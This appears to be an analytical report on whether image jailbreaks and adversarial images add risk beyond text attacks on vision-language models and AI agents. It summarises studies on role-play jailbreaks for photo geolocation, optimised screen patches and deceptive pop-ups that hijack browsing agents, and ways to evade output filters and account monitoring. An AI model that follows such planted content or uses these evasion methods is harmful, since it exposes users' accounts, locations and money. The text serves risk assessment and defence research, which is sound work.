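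Chameleon's design includes an obstacle of this kind. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a tiny change to a pixel may have no effect, and the attacker can't calculate gradients in the usual way. Rando and colleagues approximated the conversion with a smooth function so that they could calculate gradients. Images built with one approximation stopped working entirely when the model processed them normally. Images built with another still worked, but their success rate fell from 71% to 48%.

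Text is easier to defend in one respect, because automated attacks on it often produce strange strings. A developer can measure a prompt's perplexity, or how improbable it is under a language model, and block prompts that score too high. Rando and colleagues found that GCG suffixes raised the average perplexity per token by 2.5, while optimised images lowered it by more than 1. A threshold that caught the suffixes would therefore miss the images.

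The advantage is smaller than it appears. When the researchers optimised suffixes on ten requests together, perplexity rose by only 0.14. Hand-written jailbreaks can be entirely normal prose, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to detect them. AISI's results show that there is no complete defence against text jailbreaks either.

The inability to defend every pixel is also less serious for closed models than for an image classifier whose weights are public. The developer can calculate gradients on its own model and generate as many adversarial images as it wants for training. Attackers without the weights have to build attacks on other models and hope they transfer, which has so far been unreliable against the leading models. Most attackers would therefore find this weakness difficult to use, even though it is in principle the hardest image weakness to repair.

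### Filters on the answer

A filter on the model's answers can avoid much of this difficulty, because the harmful instructions come out as text. Azulay and colleagues tested this by running Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a text classifier that needs little compute, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the compliant answers and rarely flagged refusals. The developer wouldn't need to anticipate the cipher or train the filter on images.

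However, the test was fairly easy. The attack included an instruction to write out the decoded request before answering it, so the text often contained a plain statement of what the attacker wanted. An attacker could omit that instruction, but in early trials without it, the models misinterpreted the task much more often. An attacker who evaded the filter this way could therefore lose many successful answers.

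The researchers also counted answers that the classifier labelled "controversial" as flagged. They checked for false alarms on refusals, which are usually easy to recognise, rather than on the ordinary answers that make up most traffic. False alarms matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. In the human review by Balaji and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 51% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 2.9% of safe ones. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a filter with those error rates would catch 51 of the 100 harmful answers in every million and raise about 29,000 false alarms. A production filter has to be much more accurate than that, whatever channel the request comes through.

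Attackers can also ask for answers in code words, which Anthropic designed its exchange classifier to catch. If the request is in an image and the classifier accepts only text, it doesn't receive the part of the exchange that would explain the code. Combining an image request with a disguised answer would then be harder to catch than using either alone. The developer could fix this by including the image, a transcription of it or the model's internal activity in the check.

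Output filters are less suited to AI agents that act on their user's behalf. An agent in a cyberattack may issue many commands that each resemble normal system administration, and some of the damage may occur before it writes a final report. A safeguard would have to examine the sequence of actions and stop the agent early. The commands are usually text even if the instruction was an image, so this problem affects text attacks almost as much as image attacks.

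### Monitoring accounts

Images make records somewhat harder to store and search. An uncompressed 512 by 512 pixel colour image takes up about 786 kilobytes and a 200-word request takes up little more than one kilobyte, though compression reduces the difference. An investigator can search old text prompts for a chemical's name in seconds, but has to extract text or generate descriptions before searching images the same way.

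How easily a human reviewer can spot an image attack depends on the type of image. A reviewer can read a request written as text in an image at a glance. But a photograph optimised to jailbreak the model may look normal, and the reviewer would need the surrounding conversation or the model's answer to understand what happened. In either case, the answer is still searchable text unless the attacker disguised it.

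Optimised images can also make an attack easier to detect, because the attacks in FORCE and *Jailbreak Connectivity* both need many submissions to the closed model. A monitor can count refusals and near-identical uploads without analysing what the images show. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but would have to create and pay for them.

Monitoring is weaker against a jailbreak that works on the first try, whether it uses an image or text, because there are no failed attempts to notice. The developer would have to recognise the harmful answer, or a pattern in the account's requests over time.

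## Harms for which a text jailbreak may be no substitute

A text jailbreak can replace an image jailbreak only if the attacker can put the request into words and type it to the model. The redundancy argument may therefore not hold when an attacker wants to find out where a photograph comes from, because they can't describe it in enough detail, or when they want to hijack another person's AI agent, because they can't type that person's prompts.

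### Requests that need a picture

A model has to process an image to work out where a photograph was taken, identify a stranger in it or, in laboratory work, assess a cell culture from a picture. But the jailbreak can still be text. If a stalker uploads an ordinary selfie and types a jailbreak beside it, the typed words get past the refusal, and the selfie only supplies clues to the person's identity or location.

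*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested this combination on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models refused many plain requests to identify where a photograph was taken, and Claude answered only 29% of explicit requests for coordinates. The researchers then typed a role-play scenario before the request and left the photographs unaltered. With well-chosen scenarios, both models answered every time.

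That left nothing for an image jailbreak to add. One could have added more in the paper's main tests, on everyday photographs and street views, where the typed scenarios had a response rate above 70% or above 80% (the paper gives both figures). Some of the other replies may have failed because the model couldn't tell where the place was, which no jailbreak can fix.

The jailbroken answers were off by about 20 km on average, which is close enough to suggest a city but not a home. However, a few very bad guesses can raise an average a lot, so many answers may have been much closer. Accuracy also depends on the picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 VLMs did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media.

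A stalker often doesn't need a jailbreak to find out where a photo was taken. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* describes a trial in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all recognised the Strand in London from a photograph when simply asked. They could name only the country for a nearly empty road in Russia. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models but used their typed scenarios on only two, apparently because GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Plus didn't refuse in the same way.

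Small open-weight models also readily give locations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, compared the answers of four such models with human judgements of how much detail suited each picture, and found that 23–44% of the answers were too specific without a jailbreak. This measures how specific an answer was, not whether it was correct, so an answer that named the wrong street would count.

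Open-weight models may be worse at working out where a photograph was taken. Wang and colleagues left them out of their study because, according to earlier studies, they couldn't yet tell precisely where people's photographs were taken. If that is still true, open-weight models are a weaker substitute for closed models here than for many typed requests, and jailbreaking a closed model adds more risk, although a text jailbreak can be used to do it.

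Even a refusal can help a stalker, because more than 94% of the refusals that Wang and colleagues collected described the visual clues to the location and withheld only the final answer. A person could then look up those clues with a search engine. The researchers also mention a man who used a Japanese pop idol's selfies to work out where she lived and then assaulted her, though they give no indication that he used an AI model.

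There is less evidence about identifying strangers. The Decoder reported that researchers got GPT-4 to analyse faces in real photographs by falsely claiming in the prompt that the images were AI-generated. This was again a text jailbreak used with an ordinary picture. However, the model is old, and analysing a face is easier than naming the person. A chatbot may be unable to name a private person whatever jailbreak the attacker uses, because it may never have learned which name goes with the face.

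A face-search tool is a more direct route. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial-recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers and social media accounts. The tool requires no chatbot, but Clearview sells mainly to police forces, so an ordinary stalker may not be able to use it.

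For requests like these, premise 2 holds only if a text jailbreak with the photograph attached counts as an alternative, since text alone won't do. The added risk then comes from the model's ability to read images, not from image jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2023 judgement that images add little to a model's capabilities in areas such as weapons doesn't extend to working out where a photograph was taken. But blocking every image jailbreak would barely reduce this misuse while typed jailbreaks still work. Image jailbreaks would add risk if a developer trained its model to resist typed requests for a location but not the same requests written across the photograph.

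### When the attacker isn't the user

An AI agent that browses the web or operates a computer usually takes screenshots to decide what to click next. Anything on the screen, including material from strangers, becomes part of its input. An attacker who controls some of that material can try to redirect the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Because the user has asked for nothing harmful, the attacker may not have to overcome a refusal.

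Most of the alternatives in premise 2 don't help this attacker, who wants the victim's money, files or accounts rather than information. Neither a web search nor an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer can provide those. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) say in *MIP against Agent* that it is unclear whether harmful text from a chatbot is any riskier than what people can already find online, whereas a hijacked agent can act on the victim's computer.

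The dilemma about weights also does not arise when the target is someone else's agent. An attacker who downloads the model behind the agent can change only the downloaded copy, but an image optimised on that copy may also work on the victim's, because the weights are the same. Optimised images can therefore be useful for hijacking an agent that runs on an open-weight model, even though they are nearly useless for jailbreaking the model itself.

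Aichberger and colleagues tested this with agents that operate Windows computers and run on Llama 3.2 Vision models. They tried to make the agent write and run a short harmful program by altering the pixels in one patch of the screen, about a seventh of its area. The patch was either part of the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. One program overloaded the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. Neither does much damage, but the same method could presumably make an agent run something worse.

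Patches built for a single screen never worked on a different one. The researchers also built patches on 12 tasks and 12 screens together and tested them on 12 new tasks and 12 new screens. These patches succeeded every time when the agent always chose its most likely output, and 75–90% of the time when its output varied randomly. When the agent came across a patch partway through an ordinary task, on a screen that hadn't been used to build it, the success rate was 38–67%.

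Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, ran a larger test in which the attacker controlled one picture on a web page, such as a product photograph. The attacker tried to get the agent to click on that product instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen. The 2,250 tasks covered 13 public websites and a test shop. The researchers included only tasks on which the agent had chosen something else without an attack, so every success was a change in its behaviour.

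They adjusted each picture using the agent's code and the weights of its model, and varied the picture's position and neighbours during the process so that the attack would survive changes to the page. For comparison, they planted a written instruction in the text attached to the same product or profile. Because both attacks faced the same tasks, the bounds on added risk apply:

| Agent | Planted text | Adversarial image | Least and most that images add |
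|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 90.0% | 83.8 to 90.0 points |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 85.4% | 80.4 to 85.4 points |
| VisualWebArena, page structure as text | 9.6% | 96.2% | 86.6 to 90.4 points |
| VisualWebArena, numbered marks on the screenshot | 4.8% | 95.8% | 91.0 to 95.2 points |

Rearranging the page reduced the images' success on SeeAct by at most about eight points. In 87% of complete runs, SeeAct went on to make the purchase or booking the attacker wanted. The images' leads over text here are by far the largest in any direct comparison of the two.

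### Would better planted text do as well?

The text in that comparison was much weaker than the images. Han and colleagues used a fixed text template adapted from an attack on web forms, whereas an algorithm had optimised each image against the target model. As with jailbreaks, a fair comparison would test the images against the best text the attacker could plant.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more effective planted words can be. The attacks used pop-ups that resembled routine website notices and led to a page the attacker controlled. A language model revised the pop-ups' wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence protecting the agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's final aim, such as entering login details or downloading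 a file, before any alarm was raised.

These pop-ups succeeded in about 92% of cases, averaged over 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive the page's structure. The attacker did not need the model's weights or pixel optimisation.

The 92% for pop-ups and the 91.9% average for Han and colleagues' images aren't directly comparable. The pop-up attacker controlled more of the page and could test attacks against the defence, but had to get past defences that Han and colleagues' main test didn't include. Still, the pop-up results make it doubtful that images would keep an 80-point lead over well-designed text.

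An agent that sees only screenshots receives even the words in a pop-up as pixels. For such an agent, the useful distinction is between words that a person could read and pixel changes that carry no readable message, though a filter on typed text would miss both.

How much an adversarial image adds also depends on what else the attacker can put on the page. In *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters pixels across a whole web page by changing its source code, and anyone who can do that could also add text. A seller who uploads a product photograph usually also writes the title and description. With a profile photograph or an image advertisement, the attacker may control only the picture, but a picture can also contain readable words.

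An adversarial image may therefore still be redundant, this time because the attacker could plant words instead. The image adds risk only if a filter would block the words, a person would notice them, or the attacker has nowhere to put them.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that filters are getting better at catching malicious text, while detecting altered images remains unsolved. Han and colleagues' results support the second point. WebSentinel, a defence that looks for instructions planted in a page's text, reduced the success rate of image attacks only from 91.9% to 86.5%. If WebSentinel stopped all planted text, the images would add 86.5 percentage points to the attacker's success rate.

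But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current defences are far from stopping all planted words. They also summarise *WAInjectBench*, a 2025 comparison of detectors for attacks on web agents. Some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible alterations, but largely missed attacks with no explicit instruction or with imperceptible changes to an image. Carefully worded text can therefore evade some of the same detectors as an altered image.

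A user watching the screen may notice a strange pop-up but not a slightly altered product photograph. This gives image attacks an advantage, but a limited one, because people use agents partly to avoid watching. Words can also be hard to see. Zhang and colleagues cite research on faint text in screenshots that the AI browser Comet processed, and on instructions that become visible only after software shrinks an image. Hiding words in an image this way is still an image attack, but the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's model.

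Images have a serious disadvantage when the attacker doesn't know which model the victim's agent uses. Han and colleagues' images worked 81–94% of the time on close relatives of the attacked model, but only 5–24% of the time on other model families. Zhang and colleagues report that their successful pop-ups also worked on other agents without further changes. For an agent built on a closed model, planted words such as those in pop-ups therefore look like the better choice.

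An attacker may do better still by combining images and text. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that neither instructions placed in an image nor altered text was enough on its own, and that an attack using both did best. Where that holds, the image adds risk even if the attacker can already plant text.

Defenses against adversarial images can work, but they can also make agents less accurate on ordinary tasks. Han and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 75% of the time after they compressed the images. Adding enough random noise to lower the success rate to 46% also lowered the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 59%. Giving the items on a page random labels cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 94% to 12%, but accuracy fell to 16%, too low for the agent to be useful.

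All these results come from controlled tests. Han and colleagues swapped the pictures inside their own browser, and Zhang and colleagues used imitation websites. There appears to be no public record of an adversarial image hijacking a real user's agent. Victims might not recognise such an attack, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. But as long as plainly worded pop-ups work about nine times in ten, most attackers have little reason to optimise adversarial images.
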